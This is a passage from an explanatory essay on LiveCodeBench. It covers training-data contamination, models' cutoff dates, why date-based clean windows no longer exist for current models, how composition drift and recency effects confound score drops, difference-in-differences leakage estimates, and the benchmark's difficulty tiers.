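The other gap is in the rest of the fine-tuning data. The largest part, 16,238 problems, comes from SYNTHETIC-1, a 2025 collection recent enough to contain copies of problems from the test period. A further 7,432 come from TACO, a 2023 collection that is too old to contain any.

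Neither gap matters very much for the question Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues asked. Both training methods started from the same model and used the same problems, so a leaked problem would probably have helped both. On 32 of the hardest test problems, the best of 30 programs passed an average of 44% of the tests with the new method and 26% with GRPO. Contamination could inflate both figures, but it would not easily explain the difference. Measuring the new model's ability on unseen problems would require a cleaner test.

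*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), from October, uses a split for a different purpose. The study involves a research loop that tries out strategies for selecting training data and keeps the ones that work. For programming, the loop judges strategies on the earlier half of LiveCodeBench's fifth release and never uses the later half:

| Part of release_v5 | Problems | First problem | Last problem |
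|---|---|---|---|
| Used inside the loop | 439 | 7 May 2023 | 30 March 2024 |
| Held out until the strategy is final | 441 | 6 April 2024 | 4 January 2025 |

If a loop compares enough strategies on the same 439 problems, the one it selects will come out ahead partly by luck, and its score will be too high even if no model ever trained on the problems. The 441 later problems give a fresh estimate because the loop didn't use them to select the strategy.

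A random split would also protect against lucky choices, but splitting by date better resembles actual use, in which a model is given problems written after its training. It also prevents a subtler leak that a random split allows, in which the training set contains a later problem that borrows from an earlier one in the test set, or an editorial that refers back to it. However, the two halves may also differ in difficulty, so a lower score on the later half does not by itself prove that the chosen strategy was a fluke.

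LiveCodeBench's version names can mislead anyone who splits by release instead of by date, because each release includes the problems from earlier ones. A researcher who trained on `release_v5` and tested on `release_v6` would have trained on 880 of the 1,055 test problems. To avoid this, the project also has labels without the word "release", so `v5` means only the problems added in the fifth release.

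Researchers don't use the version labels consistently. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes "LiveCodeBench v5" as 279 problems, although the fifth release has 880 in total and added 167. The figure of 279 matches the number of problems from August 2024 to February 2025, the period that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used. Giving the start and end dates is much safer than giving a version number.

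That study also deliberately trained models on the test problems, rewarding them for being confident in their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. The researchers then tested the models on the same 279 problems and on the sixth release. With one version of the method, pass@1 on the training problems fell from 16% to 10%. Seeing a problem during training doesn't have to raise the score if the model never learns the solution. The date filter treats all exposure alike because an outsider usually can't tell whether a model saw a problem with or without its answer.

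### No clean window for current models

Both uses of the dates depend on a supply of new problems. Between March 2024 and April 2025, each LiveCodeBench release moved the date of the latest problem forward by two to four months, but then the releases stopped. The project's repository had nothing newer than release_v6 in July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, and later papers give no sign of a successor. Zhong and colleagues were still using release_v6 in September 2026, and two papers from November 2026 tested models on problems from the last months it covers.

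Models' cutoffs have moved well past April 2025. Anthropic lists June 2026 for all four of its current models: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists 18 May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for that OpenAI model. The table compares these cutoffs, and those of some older models, with the date of the last problem in release_v6. Where a developer gives only a month, the calculation uses the last day of that month.

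| Model | Cutoff | Clean window in release_v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | about 19 months |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | about 17 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | none; the last problem is 4 months too old |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | none; 5 months too old |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | January 2026 | none; 10 months too old |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | none; 13 months too old |
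| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | none; 15 months too old |

Every public LiveCodeBench problem was available for more than a year before the current models' training data ended, so the benchmark has no clean window left for them. A more generous reading of the cutoffs or a different start date would not change this. The models' scores may still be uncontaminated, as Claude 3's level results across release dates suggested in 2024, but the dates no longer provide any evidence of this.

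Researchers who still use the benchmark deal with this in different ways. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a September 2026 thesis, states that the models it uses were released after the benchmark's last problem and that contamination may have affected their performance. It justifies this by saying that it studies what happens inside a model during code generation, so the scores are not the main result. That is reasonable up to a point, but a model reciting a solution may well differ internally from one working it out.

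*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) is less convincing on this point. It uses 175 problems from January to April 2025 and suggests that their recency helps reduce concerns about contamination. But the problems were at least nineteen months old when the paper appeared in November 2026, and recency matters only relative to a model's cutoff. For any model with a cutoff after April 2025, all the problems could have been in the training data. The paper's other benchmark, Code2Bench, has 217 tasks based on code that programmers submitted between May and September 2025. That would leave a short clean window for Claude Haiku 4.5, but none for Fable 5 or anything newer.

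*Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026), also from November, uses the 131 problems from February to April 2025, partly because the documentation for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 reports results for the same period, which makes comparison easier. But the 2507 in the model's name stands for July 2025, so an evaluator who had only the release date to go by would not count any of the 131 problems as clean.

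Vals AI, an outside company that tests models, now labels its LiveCodeBench page an archived benchmark. In its ranking, 91 entries score higher than the 69.86% that DeepSeek V3.2 gets without extended reasoning. Even without contamination, it is harder to tell the best models apart when so many do well on the test.

LiveCodeBench still has problems that were not in older models' training data. To study a new training method, a researcher can take an open model from 2024, such as Qwen2.5-Coder, train it with that method, and test it on problems published after the model's release. This works only if the new training data contains nothing from the test period.

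Testing current models on problems released after their training cutoffs would require collecting newer problems, which the contest sites still publish. At LiveCodeBench's past rate of about 46 problems a month, contests from July to November 2026 would supply roughly 230 problems after the cutoff for Anthropic's current models. That would be enough for a useful test, although the results would be somewhat noisier than those from the 349 problems Jain and colleagues used for their main comparison.

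Keeping LiveCodeBench up to date with new models would be harder now than in 2024, because some developers release models sooner after their training cutoff. Anthropic released Claude 3 seven months after its cutoff, but released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, about two months after its June cutoff. On that day, even a fully up-to-date LiveCodeBench would have had only about 90 problems that the model could not have seen in training, and the chance variation in the model's score would have been roughly two to four points.

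## What a fall in scores after the cutoff shows

Release dates can show that the problems in a model's clean window are new to it, however it did on older problems. A fall in scores after the cutoff doesn't prove that the model memorised some of the earlier problems. Jain and colleagues took the 2024 falls in the scores of DeepSeek's models and GPT-4o as a sign of contamination, but scores can also fall because the newer problems are harder, or because a model is better at problems from some periods for reasons other than memorisation.

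### Changes in the mix of problems

Composition drift is a change over time in the mix or difficulty of a benchmark's problems. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and always solves 95% of easy problems, 70% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones. An evaluator tests it on 100 problems from before its cutoff and 100 from after:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share solved | 95% | 70% | 30% | |
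| Problems before the cutoff | 50 | 30 | 20 | 74.5% |
| Problems after the cutoff | 30 | 30 | 40 | 61.5% |

The earlier score is 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 74.5. The later score is 13 points lower only because 20 hard problems replaced 20 easy ones. That is a bigger fall than the eight points Codestral lost in 2024.

Drift can also hide memorisation. Suppose the harder of the two sets came first, and the model had memorised enough of its problems to gain 13 points on them. It would then score 74.5% in both periods, and comparing the scores would not reveal the memorisation.

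The simplest precaution is to compare scores within each difficulty label. In the table, the model solves the same share of easy, medium and hard problems in both periods, so a change in its overall score can only come from a change in the mix of difficulties. This comparison works less well if the labels' meaning shifts, since a problem labelled hard in 2025 may be harder than one labelled hard in 2023. Zhang and Stadie describe LiveCodeBench's later contests as harder than its earlier ones, so even a model that has memorised nothing should lose some points over time.

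### The recency effect

Even without contamination, a model's performance can also depend on how far a question is from its training cutoff, which is known as the recency effect. Training data cover some periods more densely than others, and a model's knowledge goes out of date after the cutoff. For example, a model with data up to June should forecast July's events better than December's because it knows more that is relevant to July, although it has not seen the outcome of either.

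Zhang and Stadie showed that this can look just like leakage. They used ForecastBench, a public benchmark of questions about future events, and compared each model's forecast with the crowd's forecast at the time, taken from a prediction market or forecasting site. The score is the crowd's squared error minus the model's. If the crowd gave an event a 60% chance, the model gave it 80%, and the event happened, the model scores 0.4² − 0.2² = +0.12.

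Zhang and Stadie gave each of five leading models only questions whose answers became known after its training cutoff, so it could not have memorised them. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared the scores, as an auditor would compare scores before and after a cutoff. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored significantly higher on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual reasoning would wrongly attribute these gaps to memorisation.

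The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, which could easily be chance. It had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to those months, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. The gaps had depended on how long a period the questions covered, and hardly at all on the model. Leakage was not the cause, but changes in the questions may have contributed, because the crowd's forecast is only a rough guide to a question's difficulty.

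The recency effect is probably weaker in contest programming, where correct solutions do not depend on recent events. It may still exist, because contest styles change and a model trained on problems from 2023 may be better prepared for early 2024 than for 2025. Composition drift is the more obvious concern for LiveCodeBench.

### Why the scores alone cannot settle it

More data would not solve this problem. Let g be the number of days from a model's cutoff to a problem's release, so that g is negative for older problems. The measured score S(g) is the sum of two parts:

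S(g) = H(g) + L(g)

H(g) is the honest score, which the model would get if it had seen none of the problems, and L(g) is the points that leakage adds. After the cutoff, L(g) is zero, so the measured score equals H(g). Before the cutoff, an evaluator can observe only the sum H(g) + L(g).

Suppose a model scores 60% on problems from before its cutoff and 50% on later ones. At least three explanations fit:

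| Explanation | Honest score before | Added by leakage | Measured before | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model memorised some earlier problems | 50% | 10 points | 60% | 50% |
| The earlier problems were easier for it | 60% | 0 points | 60% | 50% |
| The earlier problems were harder, and it memorised many | 40% | 20 points | 60% | 50% |

Zhang and Stadie prove the general result. If an evaluator knows only that leakage never lowers a score and stops at the cutoff, leakage could account for anywhere from none to all of the earlier score, which here means 0 to 60 points. This is because any leakage-free score from 0% to 60% for the earlier period, with the rest attributed to leakage, agrees with everything the evaluator has observed. Testing the model on ten times as many problems would make the 60% and the 50% more precise, but it would not narrow the range.

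Most of that range is implausible, because a model that solves half of all new problems could surely have solved some of the older ones without having seen them in training. But this assumes something about how the model's score would change over time without that exposure, and the evaluator has to justify the assumption with evidence other than the scores.

The same proof applies to a model whose score does not fall. If a model scores 60% both before and after the cutoff, leakage may have had no effect, or it may have raised the earlier score from 45% to 60%. The steady scores of the Claude 3 models in 2024 are therefore only weak evidence that those models had not memorised any LiveCodeBench problems.

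### Using other models to measure drift

To separate leakage from other changes, an evaluator needs some outside evidence of what the model would score without leakage, and the cutoff date provides some. A sudden drop at that date is a better sign of memorisation than a slow decline over two years, because leakage stops at the cutoff, while difficulty and recency usually change gradually.

LiveCodeBench has too few problems for a comparison of just the days on either side of a cutoff. Zhang and Stadie used the 160 days before it and the 160 days after, which gave about 207 earlier and 194 later problems for GPT-4o. Problems can get noticeably harder over such a long period, so they also measured how much the scores of other models, the controls, changed between the same two sets of problems. They then subtracted the controls' fall from the fall of the model under test, the target:

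estimate = (target before − target after) − (controls before − controls after)

This method is called difference-in-differences. An invented example shows how it works:

| | Score in the 160 days before | Score in the 160 days after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Controls | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Estimated leakage | | | 9 points |

The controls had no cutoff at the dividing date, so their seven-point fall suggests that the later problems were harder. The target fell nine points further, which is the method's estimate of the effect of leakage. The controls don't have to score as high as the target, because the method compares only changes in scores.

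For LiveCodeBench, the main controls were Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and Stadie describe both as having cutoffs after the benchmark's last problem, so either could have trained on every problem in the test. This wouldn't affect the size of the fall if it raised scores equally in both periods. For example, if exposure added 12 points in each period, the controls' scores without it would have been 68% and 61%, which is still a fall of seven points. A control whose own cutoff lay inside the window would spoil the comparison, because it could have trained only on the problems published before that cutoff.

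Exposure does cause trouble if it raises scores more in one period than in the other. Zhang and Stadie model memorisation of code by assuming that a model reproduces a known solution with some probability and otherwise tries to solve the problem. Suppose the controls in the example reproduce half of all solutions, and without memorisation would solve 60% of the earlier problems and 46% of the later ones. They would then score 80% and 73%, as in the table. The later problems would be 14 points harder for them, but memorisation would halve the drop in their scores to seven points. If the target had also lost 14 points because the later problems were harder, leakage would account for only two points of its fall instead of nine.

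### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Zhang and Stadie applied the method to published results for GPT-4o (August 2024 version, cutoff about October 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version, cutoff about April 2024). They also repeated the calculation at dates other than the model's cutoff, where a sound method should show no effect. The estimates are differences in pass@1, so +0.090 means nine percentage points.

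| Assumed cutoff | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | **+0.090** | +0.017 |
| April 2024 | −0.050 | **+0.095** |
| May 2024 | −0.048 | +0.069 |
| July 2024 | −0.056 | −0.014 |
| September 2024 | −0.006 | −0.019 |
| December 2024 | −0.029 | +0.128 |

Only the two estimates in bold are statistically significant, and each is at the model's own cutoff. Claude's estimate for December 2024 is larger but very imprecise, because the benchmark ends before the 160 days are over.

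The evidence for GPT-4o is fairly strong. The estimate was +0.094 with Gemini as the only control and +0.086 with DeepSeek. When Zhang and Stadie compared problems of the same difficulty, it was +0.089 (95% confidence interval +0.015 to +0.166), so a change in the mix of easy and hard problems is unlikely to have caused the fall. Windows of 100 to 300 days on each side of the cutoff gave estimates from +0.084 to +0.100, though the result was significant only for windows of 160 days or more. The result is also consistent with the fall that Jain and colleagues saw in an earlier version of GPT-4o.

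For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same adjustment for difficulty reduced the estimate to +0.079, just short of statistical significance. Zhang and Stadie treat the Claude result only as supporting evidence. They also checked whether the controls' own scores changed abruptly at the targets' cutoffs and found no significant break. That check was not very sensitive. At April 2024 the confidence interval ran from −0.180 to +0.040, which does not rule out a break as large as Claude's whole estimate.

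The nine-point estimate applies to problems from around the cutoff, and leakage may have been larger or smaller for older ones, so subtracting nine points from GPT-4o's overall LiveCodeBench score would not give its score without leakage. Zhang and Stadie tried two ways to calculate an overall correction, and neither worked. First, they used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the control, because its cutoff is earlier than every LiveCodeBench problem. This gave estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 points, but the older model's scores rose and fell over time in a very different pattern from GPT-4o's. A control that is too weak to respond to the same changes makes leakage look larger than it is. They also extended the trend in GPT-4o's scores after the cutoff back to the earlier problems. The correction for the August version ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 points, depending on the curve they fitted and how much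 data they used.

Even at the cutoff, the estimate may not equal the number of points gained from memorised problems. To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on text that included invented news reports about ForecastBench questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only one copy's reports gave the outcomes. At the date when the invented reports stopped, that copy's score fell by 0.052 and the other's by 0.012, so a comparison across the cutoff did detect the leak. But a direct comparison of the two copies showed that the leak had raised the score on the planted questions by only 0.024.

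Part of the difference arose because contamination made the later forecasts worse. The answer to 83% of the planted questions was no, so the contaminated copy became more inclined to answer no to everything. This did little harm on the earlier questions but more on the later ones, where yes was the right answer about twice as often. Something similar could happen with code if a model wrongly applied a memorised solution to a new problem that resembled an old one.

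### Four newer models

The published results did not cover newer models with 2024 cutoffs, so Zhang and Stadie ran four of them on LiveCodeBench. Each model wrote one program per problem, always choosing the most probable next token. The controls this time were DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M1.

| Model | Cutoff | Estimate at the cutoff | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | May 2024 | +0.005 | −0.058 to +0.072 |
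| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2024 | +0.051 | −0.013 to +0.115 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −0.119 | −0.185 to −0.051 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | December 2024 | −0.002 | −0.078 to +0.075 |

None of the four shows detectable leakage at its cutoff. DeepSeek-V3-0324 comes closest, but its estimates were larger at two earlier dates, +0.079 for April 2024 and +0.103 for May. Zhang and Stadie suggest that solutions from contests in the spring of 2024 may have entered its training data without a sharp end point, but they do not count the larger estimates as a detection. The pattern would also make sense if the data officially ran to July but contained few contest solutions from the last two months.

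GPT-5's estimate is significant but negative. Having seen the earlier problems should raise its score on them, which would make the estimate positive. The estimate is negative because the controls did better on the later problems, relative to the earlier ones, than GPT-5 did. This violates the assumption that without leakage the target and the controls would have changed by the same amount. The cause is unknown, but the controls, whose cutoffs are in 2025, may have trained more heavily on the later problems.

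This failure also weakens the other three results, which depend on the same two controls. If the controls gained on GPT-5-Mini for reasons unrelated to leakage, as they did on GPT-5, the gain could have cancelled out the effect of a real leak. Zhang and Stadie base their claim of contamination on results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which they used different controls.

### What a null result excludes

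A result that is not significantly different from zero still gives some information about how large the leakage could be. If the controls are sound, the confidence intervals make leakage of more than about seven points at the cutoff unlikely for GPT-5-Mini and Kimi-K2-0905. For DeepSeek-V3-0324 the upper limit is 11.5 points, so its leakage could have been as large as GPT-4o's.

Zhang and Stadie also recommend reporting the smallest effect that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. Based on the width of the confidence interval, that effect is roughly nine points for GPT-5-Mini, about the size of GPT-4o's estimated leakage, so the test would usually fail to detect a leak half that size.

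Some leakage would cause little or no fall in scores at the cutoff. A model may have memorised many problems from 2023 but few from the last months of its training data, because solutions take time to spread online and get into a web crawl. A wrong cutoff date can also hide leakage. If the training data run past the end of the window, the model could have seen problems on both sides of the stated cutoff, and the leakage would cancel out as it does in a control.

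The choice of controls also affects the estimate. On ForecastBench, Zhang and Stadie first compared GPT-5.5 with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoffs are only about a month later, and the result was +0.034, which was not significant. They then compared it with forecasts that two related OpenAI models had submitted before the events happened, which could not contain leaked answers. The estimate rose to +0.078 and was clearly significant. The first two controls had probably seen many of the same answers as GPT-5.5 to questions from before its cutoff, but answers to only some of the later questions, so subtracting the fall in their scores removed part of the effect.

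Finally, a model can have seen the material behind a question and still show no fall in scores after the cutoff. According to Zhang and Stadie, *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline after the cutoff on questions that a language model had written or reworded, even though the tested models had been exposed to the content. Rewording makes it harder for a model to use what it has memorised, so exposure may have inflated the scores only slightly. Even so, the lack of a decline did not prove that the training data were free of that content.

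### Other benchmarks with and without a fall

Two other benchmark papers from 2026 reported no fall after the cutoff. For *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 322 interactive contest problems, which LiveCodeBench doesn't include. In these problems, part of the input is hidden, and the program has to discover it by sending a limited number of queries to a judging program. For six models, Li and colleagues calculated the average score on all problems from a given year onwards, then repeated this with later starting years. They looked for a sudden drop and found only gradual changes.

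This method would miss many leaks, because each average includes all the later problems. Suppose a model solves 50% of 260 problems from before its cutoff and 30% of 40 problems from after it. The average is 47% for all 300 problems, 42% for the newest 100, and 30% for the newest 40. A sudden 20-point fall at the cutoff would look like a steady decline that started years earlier. Li and colleagues also had no control models to show how much harder the problems had become. They reasonably conclude only that no single sharp boundary in time seems to explain the scores.

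*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tests professional knowledge with 480 questions based on documents from regulators, licensing boards and professional societies. Of 15 models, 14 scored at least as high on questions from documents published after their cutoff as on questions from older documents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.5% on the newer material and 59.6% on the older. Krishnan and colleagues take this as evidence against memorisation.

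However, a lack of exposure cannot explain why a model would do 17 points better on the newer questions. Those questions must have been easier for it, or the difference was chance. If the questions differed that much in difficulty, that would have hidden a ten-point gain from a leak of the older ones. The newest models also had very few questions from after their cutoffs. GPT-5.4 had three, each asked three times, so its 77.8% was seven right answers out of nine. Krishnan and colleagues could not date more than half of the questions, and they assumed dates for many others based on the website. Even a correct date may not help, since a safety guide published in 2025 can repeat a rule that has been online for decades.

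Scores did fall on a third benchmark. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked models to repair crashes in the Linux kernel. They compared bugs fixed by the end of January 2025, the cutoff month of Gemini 3 Pro, with bugs fixed later. Over ten attempts per bug, Gemini 3 Pro stopped the crash in 77.8% of attempts on the older bugs and 72.9% on the newer ones. Its repair matched the developers' in 16.7% of attempts on the older bugs and 13.6% on the newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the same cutoff, showed similar differences.

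The matching repairs are the more interesting measure, because a model that had memorised a fix would tend to reproduce it. Huang and colleagues put the older bugs' advantage at 22.7% in relative terms, but the absolute difference is only 3.1 percentage points. Their percentages imply 218 older and 316 newer bugs, which would give a standard error of up to about three points, so the difference could be due to chance. They checked for composition drift and found that the two groups came largely from the same parts of the kernel and needed repairs of similar length. But bugs with equally short repairs can differ greatly in how hard they are to diagnose, and without control models there is no direct measure of whether the newer ones were harder.

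## Sorting problems into easy, medium and hard

LiveCodeBench labels every problem easy, medium or hard. Jain and colleagues introduced the labels mainly to make differences between models easier to see, but comparing scores within one label also helps to separate the effect of memorisation from that of changes in the mix of problems over time.

### Where the labels come from

The three contest sites describe difficulty in different ways. LeetCode labels each of its problems easy, medium or hard, and LiveCodeBench copies the label. AtCoder and Codeforces give each problem a number, which Jain and colleagues sorted into brackets:

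| Site | Contests used | Easy | Medium | Hard | Left out as too hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | weekly and biweekly | LeetCode's label | LeetCode's label | LeetCode's label | nothing |
| AtCoder | beginner contests | 0 to under 200 | 200 to under 400 | 400 to 500 | problems above 500, and all the regular and grand contests |
| Codeforces | Divisions 3 and 4 | 800 | above 800 to 1000 | above 1000 to 1300 | problems above 1300, and all higher divisions |

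AtCoder and Codeforces use different difficulty scales, so an AtCoder problem at 500 is not necessarily easier than a Codeforces problem at 800. The easy, medium and hard labels are not fully consistent across sites either, because the Codeforces problems are harder than the rest, even though they come only from contests for less experienced programmers.

The 511-problem version has 182 easy, 206 medium and 123 hard problems. AtCoder supplied 77 of the hard ones, LeetCode 43 and Codeforces three. Most of LiveCodeBench's hard problems are therefore among the more difficult problems in contests for beginners.

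The mix has since shifted toward hard problems. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* uses 131 problems from February to April 2025, of which 31 are easy, 39 medium and 61 hard. Hard problems make up 47% of that set, compared with 24% of the 511. Later contests may have been harder, but the labelling could also have changed. In the conference version of their paper, Jain and colleagues describe the collection process as automatic except for a few design decisions, such as updating the difficulty settings. The brackets in the table are therefore certain only for the 2024 versions.

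LiveCodeBench leaves out the hardest problems because the models of the time could not solve them. GPT-4 had an average Codeforces rating of 392, which put it in the bottom 5% of contestants. Most models would have scored close to zero on the excluded problems, so comparisons would have depended on differences of less than one percentage point. The remaining problems were difficult enough to challenge leading models in 2024, when GPT-4-Turbo solved 24.5% of the medium ones.

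### Why tiers separate models

A problem that every model solves, or that every model fails, gives no information about which model is better. The rating system that Codeforces uses makes this precise. It is a version of Elo, the system that ranks chess players, and it rates contestants and problems on the same scale. As Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, explain, a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. The standard Elo formula extends this to other problems. For a contestant rated r and a problem rated d, the chance of a correct solution is

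P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

Here is what the formula predicts for two models rated 1600 and 1800:

| Problem's rating | Model rated 1600 | Model rated 1800 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.7 points |
| 1700 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 28 points |
| 3000 | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.07 points |

The stronger model is 200 rating points ahead throughout, but only the problems at 1700 would reveal this in a test of ordinary size.

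An average over all problems mixes informative ones with uninformative ones, so it makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 75% | 20% | 64.3% |
| Model B | 99% | 80% | 45% | 74.7% |
| Difference | 1 point | 5 points | 25 points | 10.3 points |

Model B solves more than twice as many hard problems as model A, but its average is only 10.3 points higher. The lead also depends on the mix of easy, medium and hard problems. Model B would lead by 8.4 points with the proportions of the 511-problem version, and by 13.4 points with those of February to April 2025.

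Real models can also differ much more on hard problems than on a whole benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tests coding systems on 642 software engineering tasks, including a hard set of 51 that the benchmark's team chose partly because models had failed them. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini tied on the other 591 tasks. On the hard set, Astra solved 46 and Gemini 30, a difference of 31 percentage points, but their scores on the whole benchmark differed by only 2.5 points. Even the hard set did not separate the four best systems.

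Which tier best separates models depends on the models being compared. In 2024, LiveCodeBench's easy and medium problems separated two open models of about 7 billion parameters, one from DeepSeek and one from the StarCoder2 family, but the hard problems did not. For the best models, the hard problems are now more useful. *BenchEvolver* (2026) reports that these models solve over 99% of the newest easy problems and more than 90% on average across the three tiers.

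Most of the hard tier no longer separates the strongest models either. *BenchEvolver* tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 80 hard problems from LiveCodeBench's sixth version and classed 57 as saturated, leaving only 23 hard enough to be informative about models this strong. Contamination may have raised their scores, since these models had no clean window, but a test can't rank models well when they score near the maximum, whatever the reason.

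Results were similar on a separate set of 99 LeetCode problems, 33 at each level. In *PerfArena* (2026), models attempted each problem in seven programming languages. GPT-6 Astra's programs passed on 100% of easy and medium problems and 99% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard problems (99%) than on easy ones (98%). The labels still matter for smaller models, as GPT-5.4-mini fell from 99% on easy problems to 73% on hard ones.

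Vals AI, whose ranking also includes many older and smaller models, found that models with higher scores on medium problems also tend to score higher on hard ones. Scores on easy problems are less predictive of performance on the other two levels, because some models do well on easy problems but struggle with the rest. The ten highest overall scores on its LiveCodeBench page are between 87.85% and 90.52%.

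### Hard for whom?

So far, difficulty has mostly meant a contest site's label. It can also mean how many people or models fail a problem. Codeforces ratings come close to measuring human failure because they are tied to contestants' chances of success. LeetCode publishes an acceptance rate, the share of submitted programs that pass. *BenchEvolver* instead runs a chosen group of models several times on each problem and calculates how often they succeed.

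Difficulty labels agree well with model results when averaged over many problems. For their benchmark of interactive problems, Li and colleagues had experts assign each problem to a tier based on its statement, the complexity of the expected solution and, where available, contest statistics. All 16 model configurations did best on the easy tier and worst on the hard one. Gemini 3 Pro, the best overall, solved 80.3% of the easy problems, 51.2% of the medium and 36.7% of the hard.

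Agreement on individual problems is much weaker. In *Beyond Pass Rate*, Arefin (2026) tested nine small open models on 2,707 LeetCode problems in 12 programming languages. The correlation between a problem's human acceptance rate and a model's success on it ranged from 0.13 to 0.36 across models. Even at 0.36, the acceptance rate accounts for about 13% of the variation in a model's results.

The true agreement is probably closer. About 63% of the failed programs did not compile, which often reflects the model's command of the language more than the problem's difficulty. The acceptance rate is also an imperfect measure of human difficulty, because people who attempt hard problems tend to be better programmers. Still, the study offers little support for using human acceptance rates instead of testing models. Arefin also found that Yi-Coder-9B-Chat did best on easy and medium problems, while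 Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct did best on hard ones.

There is also some indirect evidence that difficulty for humans differs from difficulty for models. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained simple linear predictors to estimate a problem's difficulty from a language model's internal activity. The best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty ratings for American Mathematics Competitions problems and 0.81 for Codeforces problems. For GSM8K, where the ratings came from other models' attempts, the correlation was only 0.58. However, GSM8K contains only grade-school problems, whose difficulty varies less and is therefore harder to predict.

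In a study by Zheng and colleagues, medallists from programming olympiads labelled 584 contest problems by topic, and the researchers calculated a separate rating for each model on each topic, adjusted for the difficulty of the problems. People found problems about segment trees the hardest, with an average rating of 2629. A segment tree is a data structure for answering questions about ranges of a list, and the code for it is long but fairly standard. OpenAI's o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level on these problems. "Ad hoc" problems, which need a one-off insight, were the easiest for people, with an average rating of 1578, but most models' ratings on them were below 1500.

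Two of the paper's sample problems show the difference between these kinds of task:

- **Substring 2**, from AtCoder, asks how few digits of a long string of zeros and ones must change for a shorter string to appear somewhere in it. Checking every position could take 250 billion comparisons. The fast solution uses the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique that is difficult to reinvent during a contest but easy to apply for anyone who knows it. A model has probably seen the code many times.
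- **Colouring Game**, from Codeforces, has a row of red and blue cells. Alice and Bob take turns painting two neighbouring cells white. Alice's pair must include a red cell and Bob's a blue one, and the first player who cannot move loses. If there are more cells of one colour, that colour's player wins. Otherwise only the lengths of the alternating stretches matter, and their values eventually repeat every 34 cells. The program takes about twenty lines, but the solver first has to notice the pattern.

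Zheng and colleagues do not say which models solved these two problems. Models generally did well on topics where knowing standard techniques helps, and badly on game theory.

These strengths and weaknesses vary between models. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) compared GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by topic and tier. On medium problems, GPT-4o solved 47% of those on dynamic programming, which systematically builds a solution from smaller cases, but only 20% of those on greedy algorithms, which often depend on spotting a shortcut. Claude solved 73% of each. On hard problems, Claude did worst on dynamic programming (20%) and best on graphs (47%) among the four topics with published figures. The percentages suggest that each combination of topic and tier had only 15 problems, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

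A tier's name also means little outside its own benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 31.8% of the easy interactive problems in Li and colleagues' test, but scored 83.67% on all of LiveCodeBench, including the hard problems, when Vals AI ran it with extended reasoning. Part of the gap comes from the programming language, because Li and colleagues required C++ and a fifth of Claude's failed programs did not compile. Even so, a high score on one benchmark's hard tier does not guarantee a high score on another's easy tier.

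### LiveCodeBench Pro

Zheng and colleagues released LiveCodeBench Pro in June 2025, partly because they considered LiveCodeBench's problems too easy and its tests too weak. They are a different team from the one behind LiveCodeBench, led by researchers from several American universities. The first version has 584 problems from before 25 April 2025, taken from Codeforces, the university contest ICPC and the school olympiad IOI. It leaves out LeetCode, whose problems the team found easier and more prone to contamination. The team collects problems while a contest is still running, before solutions appear online, and uses the contest's full set of tests.

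The tiers follow Codeforces ratings:

| Tier | Rating | What the problems are like |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | up to 2000 | a world-class contestant typically needs about 15 minutes |
| Medium | above 2000, up to 3000 | combine two or more known algorithms with mathematical reasoning |
| Hard | above 3000 | more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve them |

LiveCodeBench's Codeforces problems stop at 1300, so all of them would count as easy here.

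The first results were very low. The table shows six of the 20 models in the paper:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
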